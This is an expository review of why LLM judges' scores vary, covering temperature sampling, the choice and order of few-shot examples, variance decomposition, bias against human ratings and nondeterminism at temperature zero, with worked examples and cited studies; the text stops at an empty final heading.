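# Random variation in LLM judges' scores: few-shot examples, temperature sampling and Monte Carlo trials

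## How an LLM judge produces a score, and where chance enters

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An LLM judge is such a model with a prompt that asks it to score a text or choose the better of two. Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers use LLM judges to rank chatbots, provide a training signal for other models and catch bad output before a product ships. The approach became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with one another.

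An LLM judge's scores are partly random. The same judge can give the same text a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, and changing the examples in its prompt can also change the score. Some researchers fix every setting to keep the score constant. Others average repeated judgments, try many random sets of examples and keep the best, or vary everything on purpose and report the spread. They disagree about whether a steadier score is more accurate, and whether the best of many random sets of examples stays best on new data. Both questions depend on how a judge produces a score.

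### Scoring one text and comparing two

In single-answer (pointwise) scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a number. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) uses a typical prompt, taken from the benchmark RewardBench 2. The prompt instructs the judge to weigh qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, write a short explanation, and finish with a whole number from 1 to 10. A program then extracts the last integer in the reply. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two answers to the same question. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines the judge's output as a choice of one of the two, though many prompts also allow a tie.

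The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for ten chatbots to 4,950 for a hundred. Scoring each answer separately avoids this, but Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores can miss small differences and that they shift more when the judge model changes. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists uses that still need single scores, including reward modelling, grading against a rubric and feedback to students, where a teacher wants to know how good a solution is and has no second solution to compare it with.

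Single scores also often tie, and a judge that gives two unequal answers a 7 every time is perfectly repeatable but doesn't help in choosing between them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge with a 0–100 scale used only about 20 distinct values and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. When GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs directly, it almost always named a winner.

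### What the examples in the prompt do

Few-shot examples are scored items included in the prompt to show the model how to judge. In Lail and Markham's version, the prompt contains one earlier question, the response to it and that response's score out of ten, followed by the text to evaluate. The example gives the model more text to continue from and a reference point for what, say, a 4 looks like, but it doesn't change the model's weights.

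Zheng and colleagues added three examples to a pairwise prompt, showing a win for the first answer, a win for the second, and a tie. With these examples, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders in 77.5% of cases, up from 65.0%. They cautioned that high consistency may not imply high accuracy and that the examples might introduce new biases.

An example set here means a particular choice of examples in a particular order. *Order Matters* (2025) separates the effects of selection and order on accuracy. Selection sensitivity is the variation from changing the examples under a fixed ordering rule, and order sensitivity is the variation from shuffling the same examples. A pool of 50 scored items yields about 5.5 million ordered sets of four, and a published judge normally uses one of them.

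### Checking a judge against people

Researchers check a judge against a labelled set, meaning items that people have scored. They report the judge's agreement with those scores in one of a few ways.

Spearman's correlation compares ranks. Sort the $n$ texts by human score and again by judge score, take the difference $d$ between each text's two ranks, and compute

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

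Kendall's correlation counts pairs instead. If people and the judge put $C$ pairs of texts in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then $\tau = (C-D)/(C+D)$. Both formulas assume no ties; adjusted versions exist for data with ties. Suppose people rank five texts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences sum to 4, so $\rho$ is 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are reversed, so $\tau$ is 0.6. Because the two measures can differ this much on the same rankings, a Spearman figure from one study is not comparable with a Kendall figure from another.

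Percentage agreement suits pairwise verdicts. Zheng and colleagues define it as the probability that two randomly chosen judges, one of each type, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. Random guessing would score 50% without ties and 33% with them, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

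### From logits to a score

At each step the model computes a number, the logit, for every token it could produce next. Software turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token. The temperature $T$ enters at this point:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, trace this kind of sampling back to work from 1985. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the leading token and high ones spread it out. At $T=1$ the division has no effect, so, as *Before and After Temperature* (2026) notes, the draw follows the model's own probabilities. At $T=0$ the formula would divide by zero. Software uses the limit instead and always takes the token with the highest logit.

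Suppose the next token a judge writes is its score, and the only candidates are 6, 7 and 8, with logits of 1.0, 2.0 and 1.5. At $T=1$ the exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 4.48, which sum to 14.59. Dividing each by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31. The mean score is 7.12 and the standard deviation is 0.69. Roughly half of all runs at this temperature return a score other than 7, while at $T=0$ every run returns 7.

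Now replace the example set with another that happens to swap the last two logits, so that 7 gets 1.5 and 8 gets 2.0.

| Example set | Temperature | P(6) | P(7) | P(8) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 7.12 | 0.69 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 7.15 | 0.56 |
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 7.32 | 0.77 |
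| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |

The temperature-zero score rises from 7 to 8, while the mean at $T=1$ rises only from 7.12 to 7.32. Choosing the score with the highest logit ignores how close the second-highest was, so a small change in the logits either leaves the score unchanged or moves it by a whole point.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about benchmark questions. Suppose a model's chance of answering each true/false question correctly at $T=1$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance of those chances is 1/12. At $T=0$ each chance rounds to 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, lowering the temperature to 0 also raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that averaging many samples leaves the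 expected score unchanged, whereas lowering the temperature changes it.

The example is simplified. Most judges write an explanation before the score, so chance enters at every word, and an early remark about a weak argument can shift the logits for the number at the end. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that a temperature of zero can lock in early token choices that do not represent the model's wider range of answers, and that it hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. Lail and Markham still got varying scores at temperature zero, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware. Some current models do not allow a temperature of zero. For example, users of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, must leave the temperature at 1.0 or unset, according to AWS's documentation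 (*Claude Fable 5*).

### Two sources of variance

Let $Y$ be the score of one fixed text, and let $D$ be the example set, drawn at random. The law of total variance splits the variance of $Y$ in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid D]\big)}_{s_D^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D)\big]}_{s_S^2}.$$

The first term, $s_D^2$, is the variance in the mean score from one example set to another. The second, $s_S^2$, is the average variance within a set, which comes from sampling tokens.

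If the two example sets above are equally likely, then at $T=1$ the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.53, totaling 0.54. At $T=0$ the second term is zero and the first rises to 0.25. A single judgment is therefore less variable at temperature zero, but all the remaining variance comes from the choice of examples, so rerunning one prompt won't reveal it. Averaging three samples at $T=1$ from a single random example set gives a variance of 0.19, which is lower than that of a single judgment at temperature zero.

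What does averaging do in general? Draw $m$ example sets independently and take $k$ samples with each. Write the $j$-th score from the $i$-th set as

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + D_i + S_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over all sets and samples, $D_i$ is the shift due to set $i$, and $S_{ij}$ is the sampling noise, which averages to zero within each set. The mean of all $mk$ scores is

$$\bar{Y} = \mu + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i D_i + \frac{1}{mk}\sum_i\sum_j S_{ij}.$$

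The shifts are independent of one another and the noise is uncorrelated with them, so the variances add. The first sum contributes $m s_D^2/m^2$ and the second $mk s_S^2/(mk)^2$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{s_D^2}{m} + \frac{s_S^2}{mk}.$$

The number of repeats, $k$, appears only in the second term, so repeating one prompt ($m=1$) can never bring the variance below $s_D^2$. For example, if $s_D = 0.5$ and $s_S = 0.7$ points, a hundred calls give a standard deviation of 0.50 with one example set sampled a hundred times, 0.17 with ten sets sampled ten times each, and 0.09 with a hundred sets sampled once each.

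Messing gives a longer formula of this kind for whole evaluations. It adds terms for the items, the judge models and their interactions, each divided by the number of levels that the design averages over. Miller and Wang apply the law to benchmarks, with questions in place of example sets. Resampling a model's answers reduces only the variance within questions. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the total variance by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half. The reduction cannot exceed two thirds, however many answers are sampled.

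With only a few samples per set, the variance between the observed means overestimates $s_D^2$ on average, because the means differ even when the sets have no effect. Its average value is $s_D^2 + s_S^2/k$. In the three-score example with five samples per set, that is about 0.12, while the true $s_D^2$ is 0.01. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a correction for categorical verdicts. It measures variation as the probability that two independent judgments disagree, and likewise splits this into a part within prompts and a part between them. A study that compares prompts using one call each, without such a correction, will attribute much sampling noise to the prompts.

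### Variance and bias

Everything so far concerns the spread of scores around $\mu$, the judge's own long-run average. Whether $\mu$ is right is another matter. If people would give the text a score $h$, then the expected squared error of the averaged score is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{Y}-h)^2\big] = (\mu-h)^2 + \frac{s_D^2}{m} + \frac{s_S^2}{mk}.$$

The difference $\mu - h$ is the bias, an error in a constant direction. It does not depend on $m$ or $k$. If people gave the text in the worked example a 6, more calls would still bring the judge's average closer to 7.22. Messing uses the terms reliability and validity here, and stresses that validity needs outside evidence, such as human labels.

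Real judges show both kinds of error. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ran one judge ten times on the same outputs and also compared three different judge models. The standard deviation was 0.043 to 0.054 across the reruns, depending on the metric, and 0.100 to 0.221 across the three models. On faithfulness to the source text, Mistral-Large-3 averaged 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini 0.823. At least one of these averages must be wrong, and rerunning the judges would not show which. Pooling several judges helps only where their errors differ. In the analysis of *JudgeMoE* (2026), pooling removes the noise specific to each judge but not the noise they share.

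Whether an error counts as bias or variance can depend on what the user randomises. In Zheng and colleagues' test with closely matched answers, GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of cases and whichever came second in 5%. Repeating the comparison in one order does not reduce this bias, but running it in both orders lets the user detect it and cancel much of it. Similarly, if the user keeps a single example set, its shift $D_i$ is a fixed error in every score of that text. The shift becomes variance, which averaging can reduce, only when the user draws several sets.

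Correlation with human scores reveals only some biases. A judge that scores every text two points above the human score still has a perfect rank correlation, so the bias is harmless for ranking but serious if there is a pass mark. A bias towards some feature of the texts changes the ranking. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in different words, and two of the three judges they tested rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases.

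### Two uses of Monte Carlo trials

A Monte Carlo trial is one run of a procedure with newly drawn random inputs. In work on LLM judges, the term refers to two quite different things.

One reason to run the judge many times is to estimate its expected score. The user averages the scores from all the trials, as G-Eval, an early LLM judge, did with its sampled scores. Lail and Markham describe the mean of $k$ calls as a Monte Carlo estimate of the expected score, with a variance that falls as $1/k$. For this purpose, the spread among the trials is unwanted noise.

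The other is search, in which each trial produces a candidate version of the prompt or of the scoring criteria, the written rules for what deserves which score. AutoCalibrate, for instance, has a model draft criteria from many random example sets and keeps the drafts that agree best with human scores. Search depends on differences between the candidates, and the user discards most of them. More trials bring an average closer to the expected score, but in a search they raise the winner's measured agreement with human scores even when all the candidates are equally good. This happens because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

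## How far scores move when the examples change

The first evidence that small changes to few-shot examples matter came from classification rather than judging. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) showed GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews and asked it to label the next one as positive or negative. Its accuracy ranged from near chance to near the best published results, depending on which reviews were in the prompt and in what order. Changing only the order could shift accuracy by tens of percentage points. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2022) tried all 24 orders of four examples on models of several sizes and found a similar range of accuracy. An order that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another, even within the same family.

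### Three biases and their effect on a score

Zhao and colleagues traced the swings to three biases. Majority-label bias is the model's tendency to choose the label that appears most often among the examples. Recency bias is its tendency to choose labels that appear near the end of the prompt. Recency bias can outweigh majority-label bias. When the examples were three positive reviews followed by a negative one, GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. Common-token bias is the model's tendency to choose words that are common in its training text, whatever the examples contain.

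For a judge, the labels are scores. Suppose four examples carry the scores 8, 8, 8 and 3, in that order. Majority-label bias would push the judge's scores up towards 8, and recency bias would push them down towards 3. Moving the 3 to the front would make both biases push upwards. Common-token bias would make the judge favour some numbers whatever the examples. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?*, saw something similar when they asked several models to pick a number from 1 to 10 at random. Each model favoured certain numbers, and the favourites differed between models.

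As in the earlier worked example, a modest shift in the logits can change a temperature-zero score by a whole point. This kind of bias moves the scores of all texts judged with the same examples in roughly the same direction, so averaging over 500 texts will not remove it.

Zhao and colleagues also proposed a correction. They replaced the review with a meaningless input such as "N/A", for which an unbiased model should give both labels equal probability. They then divided the model's label probabilities for each real review by its probabilities for the meaningless input, and rescaled the results. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and reduced the variation between example sets. The method does not transfer directly to judges, because an empty answer deserves a low score, so a judge that gives "N/A" a 1 is scoring correctly and that score does not isolate its bias.

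### Choice of examples against their order

Most later work focused on choosing good examples and treated their order as secondary. *Order Matters* tested that assumption in November 2025 on 15 models: OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. The tasks included sorting news articles by topic, answering multiple-choice exam questions and solving maths problems. Each prompt contained 8 to 28 examples.

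For each model and task, the experiment combined ten example sets with ten orders and measured accuracy on 500 test items. To apply the same order to different sets, it first sorted each set by a fixed rule (alphabetically, and by label where there were labels) and then applied the same shuffle to all of them. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy with set $i$ and shuffle $j$, the two measures are

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i}\mathrm{sd}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j}\mathrm{sd}_i(a_{ij}),$$

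where $\mathrm{sd}_j$ is the standard deviation across shuffles and $\mathrm{sd}_i$ the standard deviation across sets. On average, selection sensitivity was 0.0225 and order sensitivity 0.0197, or about two percentage points of accuracy each. The gap was wider on open-ended maths problems, where selection sensitivity was 46% higher, than on classification, where it was 9% higher. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than selection (0.0234 against 0.0198).

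These figures probably understate the role of order. Changing the set under a fixed shuffle also changes which example comes last, so selection sensitivity includes some of the order effect. If a given shuffle has no consistent effect across sets, we can subtract the order variance from the selection variance. The part due to the set alone is then roughly $\sqrt{0.0225^2 - 0.0197^2} \approx 0.011$, about half the order effect.

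The average of two points is far less than the swings in GPT-3, but some combinations of model and task varied much more. A user therefore can't predict the variation from the model or the task alone. When Llama 3.1 8B sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the standard deviation was 13 points across sets of examples and 9 across orders of the same examples. The same model varied by only about one point on news topics. GPT-5 nano varied by six points across orders on the encyclopedia entries and by one on grade-school maths.

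All of these tasks have right answers, and the experiment measured accuracy over 500 items, not whether the verdict on each item changed. Two prompts that each get 80% of 500 yes/no items right could make the same 100 mistakes and never disagree, or they could have no mistakes in common and disagree on 200 items (40%). So many individual verdicts can change even when accuracy barely does, and someone whose essay is being scored cares about the verdict on that essay.

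### Searching for a good order

The second experiment in *Order Matters* tested whether a user can find a good order for the examples in advance. It scored up to 128 random orders on a development set (labelled items set aside for making choices), then evaluated the best one on 500 other items. For comparison, it also recorded the average score across orders and the score of the order that did best on the test items.

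On classification tasks, searching 16 to 32 orders of the few-shot examples reached more than 98% of the best order's accuracy. On maths and other open-ended problems, 64 to 100 orders were enough to reach 95%. The benefit of a larger development set levelled off at about 250 items.

Those percentages overstate the method's benefit, because an average order also comes close to the best one. Qwen2.5 7B solved 58.9% of the grade-school maths problems with an average order, 61.3% with the chosen order and 62.5% with the best. The average order therefore reached 94% of the best order's accuracy, and the search closed two thirds of the remaining gap. The gains were largest where order mattered most. On the encyclopedia entries, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 32.6% with an average order to 63.7% with the chosen one, almost matching the best order. But Gemma 7B did slightly worse on the same task with the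 chosen order (83.8%) than with an average one (84.7%).

The winning orders did not transfer to a different kind of data. Across nine models, the best order for a set of grade-school problems scored 14.5% on a harder maths benchmark, compared with 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the benchmark's own best order. The harder benchmark's best order scored 40.0% on the grade-school problems, the same as an average order. This is less surprising than it sounds, because an "order" for maths problems here is an instruction such as "put the fifth example in alphabetical order first", whatever that example contains. The test covered only this one pair of datasets, but it gives no support to reusing a winning order on a new task without searching again.

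### Examples in a judge's prompt

There is less evidence on judges, and most of it compares prompts with examples to prompts without them. In the best-known test of this kind, Zheng and colleagues tried their three examples on GPT-4 and two weaker judges, swapping the order of the two answers for each judge.

| Judge | Consistent verdicts | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
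|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% → 63.7% | 75.0% → 21.2% | 0.0% → 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% → 55.0% | 50.0% → 16.2% | 1.2% → 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% → 77.5% | 30.0% → 10.0% | 5.0% → 12.5% |

GPT-4's gain amounts to 10 more consistent verdicts out of 80. GPT-3.5 also became more consistent, but its bias shifted from the first answer to the second. Zheng and colleagues then compared GPT-4's verdicts with people's and found that they matched about as well with examples as without. That may be because GPT-4 had written the sample judgments in the examples, so they added little information about what people prefer. The longer prompt also cost four times as much per call, and the researchers went back to the version without examples.

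Song and colleagues used many more examples. Their judge, GPT-4o, rated answers to grade-school maths problems from 1 to 10. Without examples, two runs over the same answers disagreed on nearly half the ratings. The researchers then gave the judge up to 128 examples, drawn at random for each item, with ratings and explanations that GPT-4o had produced earlier. Agreement between two runs rose with the number of examples. Adding questions and answers without ratings had almost no effect, so the ratings and explanations, not the longer prompt, seem to have made the judge more consistent.

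Song and colleagues also report better quality with examples, but GPT-4o assessed this by comparing its own explanations with and without them. The comparison used no human ratings, so it doesn't establish that the judge became more accurate. They argue that fully accurate evaluation isn't possible and that high consistency across runs may be enough. But a judge that copied the most common score in its prompt would also be highly consistent, and majority-label bias pushes judges toward doing this.

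Where researchers compared judges' scores with people's, few-shot examples improved agreement only slightly. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) gave few-shot examples to three open models that scored answers to community-health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The examples mostly led the judges to use more of the scale, raising the standard deviation of their scores across texts from 0.32 to 0.62 of the human one. The average correlation with human scores rose only from 0.081 to 0.122, and a correlation of 0.122 corresponds to 1.5% of the variance. Part of that rise may come from selection, because the researchers reported, for each model family, the few-shot judge that correlated best with people.

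Stronger models leave less room for improvement. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with three prompts: a bare instruction, a fuller one with three or four examples, and a long one with detailed rules and more examples. They measured agreement with human ratings by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha rose from 0.910 to 0.916 and then to 0.941 for the toxicity of sentences, and stayed at 0.96 for sentiment. Each step added instructions as well as examples, so the results don't isolate the effect of the examples. The researchers also did not repeat the test with different examples.

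The same study also had the judges mark answers to hard exam questions as right or wrong. The prompt changed the kind of mistakes they made more than the number. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81.3% of the judges' errors with the bare instruction and 52.4% with the longest prompt, although accuracy hardly changed. On the 47 most ambiguous questions, switching between prompts changed accuracy by 2.1 points on average but reversed 17.5% of the verdicts. Much of this movement may be ordinary sampling noise, because changing only the models' reasoning effort reversed 13.5% of the verdicts on the same questions, with no significant difference in accuracy.

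More examples do not always help. In *The Few-shot Dilemma*, Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) had seven models classify software requirements with up to 160 examples in the prompt. On the larger of their datasets, GPT-4o and three other models peaked at about 5 to 20 examples and then slowly got worse, while DeepSeek-V3 levelled off and Mistral 7B kept improving. This study also tested classification rather than judging. GPT-4o was a more consistent judge with 128 examples, but the results may differ because this study measured accuracy, not consistency. Schoch and Ji (2025) found that advice on how many examples to use can fail when the examples or their order change.

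### Relevance assessors

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from research on search engines, where researchers increasingly use LLM judges to label which documents are relevant to which test queries. In *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, Otero and Parapar (2026) ran such a judge ten times on a standard collection of queries. In each run the prompt contained one example, drawn at random from documents that people had already labelled. They scored the judge on every query using F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of documents marked relevant that really are) with recall (the share of relevant documents that the judge finds). Across the ten runs, they found "substantial variability for many queries".

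Adding one random example still raised average F1 on this collection from 0.76 to 0.84, and choosing only relevant documents as examples raised it to 0.87. But a user who draws a single example can't count on that average gain for a particular query. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Otero and Parapar plot the variation for each query but give no overall number. Each example got only one run, so the variation also includes any sampling noise.

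They responded by no longer showing examples to the judge. Instead, a model first reads the labelled documents and describes what makes a document relevant to the query, and the judge works from that description. On a collection of long documents, F1 was 0.83 with descriptions based on the relevant documents and 0.65 with the same documents pasted in as examples. Long examples are especially difficult to use because a few of them can fill much of the prompt. On short passages, the two methods performed about equally well.

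Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, asked models to copy out the relevant passages of Wikipedia articles, and compared the result with passages that people had highlighted. They used three sets of six examples, which differed in the length of the documents. All 4,858 query–document pairs in the first of their two test collections contained something relevant. GPT-4.1 mini, at temperature zero, produced these results:

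| Documents in the example set | Precision | Recall | F1 | Replies that nothing was relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 19 |
| Longer | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 173 |
| Intermediate | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 340 |

F1 barely changes from row to row, but recall varies by 14 points, and the number of times the model wrongly found nothing relevant varies by a factor of 18. With the longer documents as examples, the model highlighted more text, which raised recall and lowered precision. The best set also depended on the model. When precision is averaged over queries, the set with longer documents scored highest of the three for Llama 3.1 8B and lowest for GPT-4.1 mini. Lu and colleagues had similarly found that the best order of examples depended on the model.

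Examples can strongly affect how a judge interprets the task. In a further test, Saha and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the cases on which both models had done badly. Precision was 0.34 when the examples came from queries where only a small part of each document was relevant, and 0.16 when they came from queries where most of the document was relevant. The two sets of examples differed by design, so a random draw from one pool would usually produce a smaller difference. The examples affected only the highlighting, because the prompt for the plain yes/no verdict on each document contained none.

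Advice on choosing examples for relevance assessors is still tentative. McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025) compared seven selection strategies and recommended using many examples, all from the same query as the document to be judged. Saha and colleagues point out that the study used a single small Llama model and that labelled examples are often not available for every query.

### The missing experiment

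A literature search found no study that redraws a current judge's example set many times and reports how much its scores vary. Otero and Parapar came closest, testing a small model with ten draws of one example each.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) did the equivalent for the wording of the instructions in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They wrote four paraphrases of each judge prompt and ran all five versions on five models at a temperature near zero. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is also 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Five identical runs of one prompt reached 0.89. Across the five wordings, agreement averaged 0.40 in the paper's table of results, though its text gives 0.24. Repeating one prompt at a temperature of 0.7 gave 0.39. If the table is right, rewording a prompt reduced agreement about as much as sampling at an ordinary temperature.

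This evidence doesn't show whether new examples would change a judge's scores more or less than new wording would. Examples include scores, so they can change how a judge uses the scale in a way that a paraphrase cannot. They might also anchor the judge's scores and make the wording matter less.

The experiment would not be difficult. It would use the grid from *Order Matters*, but record scores of individual texts instead of accuracies, and score each text several times with each example set so that sampling noise can be subtracted. With 20 ordered example sets, 200 texts and five calls for each combination, it would take 20,000 calls. Until someone runs it, users who want a value for $s_D$, the standard deviation between example sets, have to measure it on their own judge.

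## The case for fixing the settings: temperature zero and one prompt

The simplest response to varying scores is to fix every setting. The user picks one prompt with one set of examples, sets the temperature to zero, specifies an exact model version and has the model judge each text once. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) is typical. Its judges ran at temperature zero "to achieve as much repeatability as possible", except in one test of output formats.

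People expect a measuring instrument to give the same reading each time it measures the same thing. If a judge's score for the same text changes between runs, a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot can't tell whether a 0.3 rise reflects a real improvement or random variation. One call per text is also the cheapest option, since judging 1,000 texts ten times each takes 10,000 calls. Other researchers can also rerun a fixed judge and expect the same numbers. *Position* (2025), a critique of LLM safety evaluations, says that papers use different settings and often don't report them clearly, so anyone who wants a fair comparison must first spend considerable effort rebuilding the earlier set-up.

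### Temperature sweeps

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a judge that scored how sycophantic a chatbot's replies were. The judge scored each of 30 replies (ten strongly sycophantic, ten neutral and ten strongly opposed) five times at each of three temperatures.

| Temperature | Standard deviation of a reply's five scores (mean) | Same (median) | Rank correlation with the intended level |
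|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

A median of zero at temperature 0.5 means that at least half the replies got the same score all five times, so all the noise came from the rest. The steady correlation supports using temperature zero, because five nearly identical scores give little more information than one. A single call at temperature zero should therefore rank these replies about as well as five calls at temperature 1.

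The test was easy, though. One of the most sycophantic replies addressed the user as "Dearest Supreme Being", and any judge should distinguish that from a neutral answer. Bohacek and colleagues also computed the correlation from the average of the five scores, so the result doesn't show how well a single score at temperature 1 would do.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found similar steadiness on less extreme material. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 sentence completions from 0 to 10 for alignment (roughly, how free they were of harmful intent). At temperature zero, 94% of the completions got the same score in all three runs. Raising the temperature to 0.3 moved the scores by only 0.21 points on average. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) summarises earlier repeat tests in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero and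 as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1.

The largest sweep is by Li, Sleem and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of Setting Temperature in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They ran two open models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 3 27B, at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3.0, with ten random seeds each. The judges compared answers directly, scored them one at a time, or scored them against a reference answer. In each format the judge either gave its verdict at once or reasoned first. Consistency here is the share of successive runs that gave the same verdict. These are the ranges over all twelve combinations on the MT-Bench questions, for which human verdicts exist:

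| Temperature | Consistency | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90–1.00 | 0.48–0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.62 |
| 3.0 | 0.55–0.93 | 0.45–0.59 |

Between temperatures of 0.01 and 1.0, each combination's agreement with people changed by at most two points, while consistency fell by up to 12 points. At 3.0, some judges also stopped following the required format, and in the worst cases 37% of replies contained no usable verdict.

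Lowering the temperature doesn't make every judge more consistent. Li and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's consistency tended to rise with temperature, and they suspect that such a small model was close to guessing. In *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (2024), one judge was more reliable on MT-Bench at a temperature of 0.75 than at 0.5 or 1. Temperature also has little effect on some kinds of inconsistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts on a pair of answers contradict each other. On its harder set, the figure for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was 0.41 at a temperature of 0.1 and 0.42 at 0.9.

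### Why temperature zero still varies

Temperature zero removes the random draw, so any remaining variation must come from the logits. The main source on how this happens is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines, September 2025).

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, adds the other 4, and rounds to 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its logits from sums with thousands of terms, and adding those terms in a different order shifts the logits very slightly.

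The operations that produce an LLM's output don't depend on which of a graphics chip's many cores finishes first. The cores' unpredictable timing is nevertheless a common explanation for why the order would change between two identical requests. He tested this explanation by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, and got exactly the same result every time.

The rounding errors in one user's logits depend on how many requests the server is processing at the same time. The server handles requests from many users in a batch, and its software divides the arithmetic among the cores according to the batch's size. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself. With a small one, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each long sum between several cores and adds up the parts at the end. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding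 errors. The user can neither see nor control how busy the server is.

A tiny shift usually leaves the leading token ahead, but it can reverse the order when two tokens are nearly tied, and all the text that follows then builds on a different word. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

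A judge that explains its reasoning before scoring encounters many such near-ties. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that, at a temperature of 0.01, judges that reasoned first were less consistent on MT-Bench than those that answered immediately, for both models and in all three formats.

Expert routing may also make outputs vary at temperature zero. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If each expert can take only a limited number of tokens from a batch, other people's requests can affect which expert handles a given token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) lists this as a possible cause, along with differences between a provider's machines, but did not isolate either. Routing doesn't necessarily add randomness. Qwen3-235B is a mixture of experts, and when Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic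 so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix makes the model slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, a set of requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions. Only people who run the model themselves can apply the fix, since users of a commercial model can't change the provider's arithmetic.

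### Ten reruns of four judges

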